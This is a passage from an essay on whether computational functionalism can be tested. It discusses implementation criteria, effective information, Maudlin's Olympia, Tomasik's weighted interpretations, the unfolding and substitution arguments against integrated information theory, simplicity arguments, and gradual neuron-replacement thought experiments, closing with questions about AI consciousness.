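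Kanai and Ma allow only interventions and measurements that belong to the system's own physical organisation. The states must also be real divisions in how the system behaves, and the current state and input must determine the next state. These conditions exclude a rock with arbitrary labels, but the desk lamp meets them in two ways. Each of the counter's four values determines the next value, and each of the two groups, "0 or 2" and "1 or 3", determines the next group. Kanai and Ma accept that a system can have several such levels and treat choosing between them as a separate problem.

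In their paper on intrinsic computational functionalism, Ma and Kanai separate the choices that a scientist makes when describing a system:

| Choice | Example | Could it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Calling a voltage "1" or "C sharp" | No, because every name gives the same predictions |
| Boundary, variables and interventions | Studying firing rates or membrane voltages | Yes, if the predicted effects don't appear |
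| Level of detail | Treating three states as one | Yes, because the system's own transitions determine the best level, given the other choices and a way to compare levels |

Critics such as Lerchner are right about names, they argue, but wrong to treat the other choices as more naming.

One way to compare levels is *effective information*, a measure that Erik Hoel and others have used. It is the number of bits that a system's next state reveals about its current one if someone sets the current state at random. Suppose a system has four states. From 1, 2 or 3 it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from 4 it stays at 4. With all four states, the effective information is

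¾ × log₂(4/3) + ¼ × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits

If we merge 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, each of the two remaining states always leads to itself, and the effective information is 1 bit. The two-state description is therefore better by this measure, regardless of what the states are called. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a kind of causal structure, uses a different measure and might favour a different level. Ma and Kanai admit that the choice of measure depends partly on what one takes consciousness to be.

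They also admit that nothing inside a system selects its boundary and variables, and that data may not single out one choice. They rely on prediction to rule out bad choices, which will lead to forecasts that fail. But more than one choice may pass. For example, a description using firing rates and one using membrane voltages might both pass every test and yield different structures.

A functionalist could still insist that only one of these structures matters for experience, even if nobody knows which. This position is consistent, and it doesn't make consciousness relative to an observer, because the brain's causes and effects exist whether or not a scientist measures them. But then a law connecting that structure to experience would explain consciousness, and predictive success would only help scientists find candidates for the structure. Ma and Kanai don't claim more than this. They don't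 think a small Hopfield network is conscious, even though it meets their criteria.

### Machinery that never runs

Most of these replies to the triviality problem rely on what a system *would* have done. Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that this is the wrong kind of fact to explain an experience. His imagined machine, Olympia, follows a fixed routine that reproduces one run of a supposedly conscious program. Olympia couldn't have responded correctly to any other input, so it doesn't implement the program. Maudlin then attached spare machinery that would take over if the input were different. Olympia would now respond correctly to other inputs, even though the spare machinery never moves during the actual run. If computational functionalism is true, adding these idle parts could make Olympia conscious.

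Tomasik gives a version with ordinary software on Reducing Suffering. He imagines running a supposedly conscious program on one input, then replacing its variables with the values they had during that run and deleting every branch the run didn't use. On the same input, the shorter program does roughly the same things as the original. It is hard to believe that unused lines of code in memory could affect what the program feels during the run.

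The predictive criterion faces the same difficulty. If it requires only correct forecasts of the rest of a run, both programs pass, but so does a recording. If it also requires correct forecasts for new inputs, it excludes both the recording and the shortened program.

One reply is to accept that unused parts matter. A night watchman is guarding a building even if nobody tries to break in, partly because of what he would do if someone did. But guarding is a role, while pain seems to be something that is happening.

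In 2008, Colin Klein argued instead that a computation consists in the working parts of a system exercising their own dispositions, such as a gate's disposition to open at a certain voltage. Spare machinery doesn't change the dispositions of the parts that are running, so a system can carry out part of a program even if it couldn't handle every input. This account handles the deleted branches well, and it still excludes a recording, because no frame of a film produces the next one.

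Tomasik's other change, replacing variables with stored values, is harder to judge. Replacing a few calculations with their results hardly alters the program, but replacing all of them leaves only a list of outputs. A functionalist would need to explain where in between experience stops, or else accept that it fades gradually.

### Weighing every interpretation

Tomasik doesn't look for a cut-off. Besides weighting interpretations by their simplicity, he gives more weight to those that would still have worked in slightly different circumstances, and to those under which the system would have followed the program's other branches had the input been different. Let *p* be the system, *c*(*p*, *i*) the computation it performs under interpretation *i*, *V* the moral value of that computation, and *w* the interpretation's weight. The weights for each system add up to 1, and

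moral value of *p* = sum over all *i* of *V*(*c*(*p*, *i*)) × *w*(*p*, *i*, *c*(*p*, *i*))

Suppose a machine had only two interpretations. A simple one makes it a thermostat, with a value of 1. The other makes it a suffering mind, with a value of −500, but takes ten more bits to specify. If weights halve with each extra bit, the second interpretation gets a weight of 1/1,025. The total is then about 0.51, so the second interpretation cancels almost half of the thermostat's value. A rock could also have a tiny amount of moral importance because of the minds that someone could read into it. But the weights make Maudlin's problem less dramatic, because removing unused branches would lower an interpretation's weight instead of switching an experience off.

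Tomasik thinks that physics is all there is, and that we attribute consciousness to physical systems by taking a *phenomenal stance* towards them. How much weight to give simplicity then depends on what we care about. He doesn't offer these weights as a theory of when pain really occurs, and they would make little sense as one, because whether a person is in pain doesn't depend on how we interpret them. The critics' argument doesn't apply to his view, because he rejects its premise that consciousness is independent of how anyone describes a system.

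McLean finds this premise hard to give up. Whether a picture shows a duck or a rabbit may depend on how we interpret it, but he thinks nobody looking at it could be wrong about having a visual experience. Other cases are less clear. If someone half asleep turns off an alarm by pressing a button labelled "I am conscious", and later remembers nothing, it isn't obvious that there is a definite answer to whether the label was true. But unclear cases like this don't make the clear ones a matter of interpretation.

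Two people could agree on every prediction about a robot's behavior and internal states and still give different weights to interpretations of it. If Tomasik is right, neither of them has overlooked a fact about whether the robot suffers.

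## Can predictions test computational theories of consciousness?

Most scientists who study consciousness assume that there is a fact about whether a robot suffers, and that a good theory should get it right. To test such a theory, they have to compare predictions about what a system does, such as which button a person will press, with predictions about what the system experiences. The predictive criterion uses only predictions about what a system does.

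In a binocular rivalry experiment, a researcher shows a cat's face to a person's left eye and a red house to the right eye. The person sees only one picture at a time, and which one they see changes every few seconds. A theory of consciousness might predict from a brain scan that the person is seeing the cat. The researcher can't observe the experience directly, so they ask the person to report it by pressing a button, or watch for an eye movement that usually accompanies such reports.

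Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, call the first step prediction and the second inference. If *o* is all the data from one trial, the theory fails the test when

inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*)

The experience inferred from the report is then not among those the theory predicts from the scan. They contrast this with a theory of temperature. A physicist who calculates a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules can check the answer with a thermometer, which measures the temperature independently. But the state of a person's brain determines both the scan and the button press, so two systems that work alike will give the same reports even if only one of them is conscious.

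### Unfolding a network

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, measures a system's causal structure with a number called Φ (phi). Φ is roughly the information the system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. It is zero in a *feedforward* network, where signals travel in only one direction, and greater than zero in a *recurrent* network, where signals also loop back.

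Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use the fact that a feedforward network can do anything a recurrent one can. The Even/Odd automaton gives a small example. A recurrent version stores its state in one unit, which is 1 for Odd, and feeds it back at every step:

new *s* = 1 if exactly one of old *s* and the new digit is 1, otherwise 0

A feedforward version can handle three digits with three units. The first unit copies the first digit, and each of the others combines the previous unit's output with the next digit. If the digits are 1, 0, 1, both networks output 1, 1, 0. The feedforward network needs more units for a longer string, but someone who sees only the digits and the outputs can't tell the two networks apart.

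The unfolding argument has four premises:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness with physical measurements that rely on people's reports.
2. For every recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input–output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't assume that some internal activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

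Suppose surgeons replace the parts of a person's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The person still talks about the sound of rain. If supporters of IIT accept that the person hears as before, their theory is false. If they deny it, Doerig and colleagues argue, no experiment could support the theory, so it is outside science.

Conversely, an engineer can insert a device with a very high Φ into a feedforward network without changing the network's output, by cancelling the device's effect on the signals. With the right device, the network could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was smelling ham.

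Φ can still be a useful sign of consciousness in people. A practical stand-in for it is low in people in a coma and high in people who are awake. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains are recurrent because feedforward ones would usually need far more neurons, and space in the skull is limited.

They think functionalist theories escape the argument. On *global workspace theory*, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. A feedforward network can do this too, by copying the information from layer to layer so that other processes can read it at any point. But a vast table of stored answers could give the same reports without making anything available to other processes. A workspace theorist who denies that the table is conscious faces much the same dilemma as a supporter of IIT. The argument therefore applies to functionalists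 who think the algorithm matters, and only those who care about inputs and outputs alone escape it.

### Same report, different prediction

Kleiner and Hoel generalise the argument. A *substitution* replaces one system with another that gives the same reports, but for which the theory predicts an incompatible experience.

| System | Report | Inferred experience | Predicted experience |
|---|---|---|---|
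| Original | "I see a cat" | Cat | Cat |
| Substitute | "I see a cat" | Cat | None |

If the inference from reports is right in both cases, the theory is wrong about the substitute. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the internal data can vary freely while the reports stay fixed, and the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions, such substitutions exist for every possible report. Under these conditions, either the theory is already false or every inference from reports is wrong.

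A theorist could avoid this by tying predictions to reports, for instance by holding that people experience exactly what they can report. But then no experiment could test the theory by revealing a mismatch between the two. Kleiner and Hoel hope that predictions and reports can depend on each other only partly, but they know of no theory or method that achieves this.

Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that changing a system's internals needn't change a theory's prediction about its experience. One of his examples is a pair of tollbooth circuits that count to eight and start again, one with feedback and one without. The same stage of the count is encoded as 100 in one circuit and 111 in the other. IIT distinguishes the two circuits, but a theory based only on the stage of the count predicts the same experience for both, so swapping them can't falsify it.

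This reply defends theories such as canonical functionalism, which treats states that behave alike as the same state. It is less help to a functionalist who thinks that two programs with the same outputs could differ in experience. And the more closely a theory's predictions follow from behaviour, the less anyone can learn by comparing those predictions with behaviour.

The theorem also assumes that the same report always supports the same inference, whoever or whatever gives it. A researcher might instead trust a person more than a table of answers, because the person has a brain like hers. Kleiner and Hoel object that if only human reports counted, an animal's pain behaviour would be no evidence against a theory that denied it was in pain. But an octopus's behaviour can count as evidence even if it counts for less than a person's. Kleiner and Hoel also object that magnetic stimulation might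 change a theory's prediction for a human brain without changing the person's report. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), which applies the substitution argument to language models, leaves open whether a substitution that makes only some of a theory's predictions fail should falsify the theory.

### What a system is and what it does

Supporters of IIT accept that recurrent and feedforward systems can behave identically, but they deny that this is a problem, because they never held that consciousness depends on behaviour. They begin with properties they think every experience has, and infer what a physical system needs to have them. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) gives the example of a machine that keeps a camera pointed at a moving dot. The machine does something people do with their eyes, but this is no reason to assume that it experiences space as they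 do.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small networks that behave alike and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. The theory still assigns them different causal structures, and so different experiences, because their units affect one another in different ways. An engineer could find these causal differences by intervening on single units, so predictions can test for them as they can for any other feature of a circuit. But the interventions wouldn't show that the differences matter to experience.

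*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recounts how Tononi and Christof Koch applied the theory to a computer that simulates a brain down to the biophysics of its neurons and synapses, and concluded that it would not be conscious. In 2024 Findlay and colleagues examined a small case, an ordinary computer that perfectly simulates a simple network of logic gates. Each gate in the network acts directly on its neighbours, whereas the computer represents the gates as numbers in memory and uses the same few circuits to update them in turn. The two therefore have very different causal structures, and according to IIT the computer doesn't have the network's experience, however good the simulation is.

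Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify the causal structure it lacks. IIT does this. A functionalist can accept IIT's description of the hardware and still deny that experience depends on the hardware.

*A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) reports that some supporters of IIT also answer the argument's fourth premise by saying it is fair to use what is known about people's brains when comparing a person with a black box. This is reasonable up to a point. If a measure of brain activity has matched many people's reports, a doctor can use it on a patient who can't speak. Applying it to a feedforward implant is riskier, because the implant lacks the feature whose importance is disputed. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that the outcome of the dispute will depend on how well each theory explains human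 consciousness, not on how sophisticated machines become.

*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) also argues that if two systems can say the same things about experience while only one has any, then experience makes no difference to what they say. People's descriptions of their experience would then be untrustworthy, yet IIT starts from them. A supporter of IIT can reply that each of us knows our own experience directly. But a feedforward copy of that supporter would give the same reply, so it only partly answers the objection.

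### Is a physical rule simpler?

When two theories predict the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Some opponents of computational functionalism argue that this settles the matter in favour of a physical theory, such as the theory that experience is a pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field.

Their argument uses *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of forecasting from data. Its forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts of every program that reproduces the data so far, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

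Suppose the data are everything one person has experienced. A program that predicts them could have a part that simulates physics, a part that picks out the person's location, and a rule that turns the physical state there into an experience. A physical theory's rule might derive experience directly from a physical field. A computational theory's rule seems to need more steps. For a mind running as software, it has to turn voltages into bits, bits into numbers, and numbers into the program's variables, and each step makes the rule longer. If it is 20 bits longer than the physical theory's rule, it gets about a millionth as much weight.

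The argument has five premises:

1. People should balance accuracy against simplicity, as Solomonoff induction does.
2. The best model of a person's experience divides into physics, a location and a rule for reading off experience.
3. Computational rules are longer than physical ones.
4. Physical rules fit the data at least as well.
5. The best rule for one person's experience is also the right theory of everyone else's.

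Few people reject simplicity altogether, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and nobody has written either rule. The second premise is also uncertain, because the shortest program might mix its parts so thoroughly that it has no separate rule to measure. The fifth is easier to accept, because without it someone could believe a physical theory of their own mind and a computational theory of everyone else's.

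The argument depends most on the third premise. A short general definition of implementation would remove the penalty for layers, because the rule could then be "find whatever implements computation C, and read the experience from its state". The rule would include the definition only once, so it would be no longer for a mind written in a high-level language than for one wired into a chip. Anyone who thinks such a definition exists therefore has good reason to reject the premise.

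A program would have to be able to apply the definition. "Use the shortest mapping" wouldn't work, because no general method finds the shortest program, although a search with a time limit might work. Ma and Kanai think that whether a system meets their criteria is a definite question if someone can write down the system's transitions and possible interventions. But their criteria don't specify where a system's boundary is or which variables matter, so the definition would have to specify both.

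Even with a short definition, the computational rule would have to start from physics and add to it. It would be shorter than the physical rule only if the physical rule were complicated for other reasons. That is quite possible, because a physical rule has to specify which field patterns feel like toothache and which feel like seeing red. If people with very different hardware could have the same experiences, the rule might also need a separate clause for each kind of hardware. A defender of the physical theory would reply that different hardware gives different experiences, so the extra clauses aren't needed.

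The penalty for layers is also doubtful for the existing data. Those data are about human experiences, which come from brains, so a rule that fits them doesn't need to decode a computer's arithmetic. The layers matter only when someone extends the rule to machines, and there are no agreed data about what machines experience.

This leaves the fourth premise. A functionalist might say that if engineers changed a brain's field but preserved its computation, the person would notice no difference, which would refute the physical theory. A physical theorist could answer that the experience did change, but the person could not say so. We could then no longer use reports to decide between the theories and would have to rely on simplicity alone.

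### Two things that always come together

In a 2026 essay, Natesh Ganesh, who earlier defended functionalism against substitutions, argues that induction will lead careful observers to computational functionalism whether or not it is true. Solomonoff induction, by contrast, was supposed to favour physical theories. In Bishop and Nasuto's account of Ganesh's argument, the right computational structure and the right biological constraints have occurred together in every case where people can confidently attribute consciousness.

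More studies of living brains can't show whether computation would be enough for consciousness without the biology, because living brains have both. Suppose a farmer always waters the fields that she fertilises and never waters the others. If the watered fields grow better, she can't tell whether the water, the fertiliser or both made the difference. More harvests won't help unless she gives some fields only water or only fertiliser.

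Bishop and Nasuto conclude that functionalists now have to provide evidence that computation is sufficient for consciousness, and that none has done so. That seems right, but their own view has the same problem. They think consciousness requires a system that maintains itself through metabolism, and the same data can't show that metabolism is necessary. Only systems that have the computation without the metabolism, or the reverse, could show which one matters, and people don't agree on which of those systems are conscious.

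### Replacing a brain bit by bit

In a thought experiment, Chalmers separates biology from computational organisation by gradually replacing a person's neurons with chips while keeping the organisation the same.

Suppose the person is looking at a ripe tomato, and that a brain made entirely of chips would have no experience. As chips replace her neurons, her experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron, or perhaps a tiny part of one, ends all her experience. If it fades, at some stage the tomato looks dull pink to her. But she still sincerely says that it looks bright red, because her brain is organised as before. She is then completely wrong about what she is experiencing, even though she is alert and reasoning well. Chalmers finds both options implausible and concludes that her experience would stay the same.

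Schwitzgebel replied that a sceptic needn't trust such reports. But even a sceptic may find it odd that the error could grow gradually in someone who began as an ordinary person.

Another difficulty is deciding how much of a neuron each chip must copy. Bishop and Nasuto point out that ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Outside the cell it breaks down into adenosine, which generally makes neurons less active over longer periods. A chip that copied only a neuron's electrical pulses would miss these effects, and the person's behaviour might eventually change. Engineers could in principle reproduce these effects too, if the chips were fast enough. But the argument would then show only that a very detailed copy of a brain is conscious, not that every program with similar abilities is.

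### Experiments that could help

Supporters of IIT could accept some replacements. If each chip affected its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, the brain's causal structure would survive. A conventional computer that simulated the same neurons would be a different matter. The camps therefore make different predictions about experience, assuming that the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before:

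| Change | Computational functionalism | IIT | Electromagnetic field theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips wired like the old neurons | No change | No change if the causal structure is the same | Change if the field is different |
| A computer running the same algorithm as the old neurons | No change | Change or loss | Change if the field is different |
| A different field, with the same neurons firing at the same times | No change | No change if the causal structure is the same | Change |

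In every row, the person gives the same reports as before because the same signals reach the muscles. So even if these experiments were done perfectly, we could not settle anything from the reports alone.

Imperfect versions might be more informative. Suppose people with computer implants kept reporting that sounds had become faint, while people with chips wired like neurons didn't, even after engineers had matched the signals as closely as they could. This would be some evidence for IIT, although a functionalist would suspect that the engineers had missed a signal. Similarly, if the brain's field affects when neurons fire, changing it could change what people say. Scientists could study that effect with ordinary experiments, but a functionalist could then count the field as part of the computation.

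Experiments on people can still test which computation goes with consciousness. In a *masking* experiment, a researcher briefly shows an arrow and then a second shape, which can make the arrow invisible depending on the delay between them. Global workspace theory predicts that information about the arrow will spread widely through the brain when people see it and not when they don't. If people reliably saw the arrow without that spread, that would be evidence against the theory. Research groups have also registered conflicting predictions from the workspace theory and IIT in advance, so that neither side could change them afterwards. Such results can favour one account of human consciousness over another, but they don't solve Ganesh's problem, because everyone tested has a living brain.

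Machines could supply the missing cases if people knew how to interpret them. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts both "of course AI is not conscious" and "your AI is probably already conscious", and recommends studying AI systems in psychological and computational terms. Language models are hard to interpret because they learn from text in which people describe their experiences, and would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not they had any experiences. Researchers could instead train a system on data with no mention of experience and see whether it produced questions about why red looks the way it does. A functionalist could count such questions as evidence of consciousness, especially if interventions showed that they came from the system's monitoring of its own states. A supporter of IIT would predict that an ordinary computer could produce the same questions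 without experiencing anything, and would want to examine the hardware.
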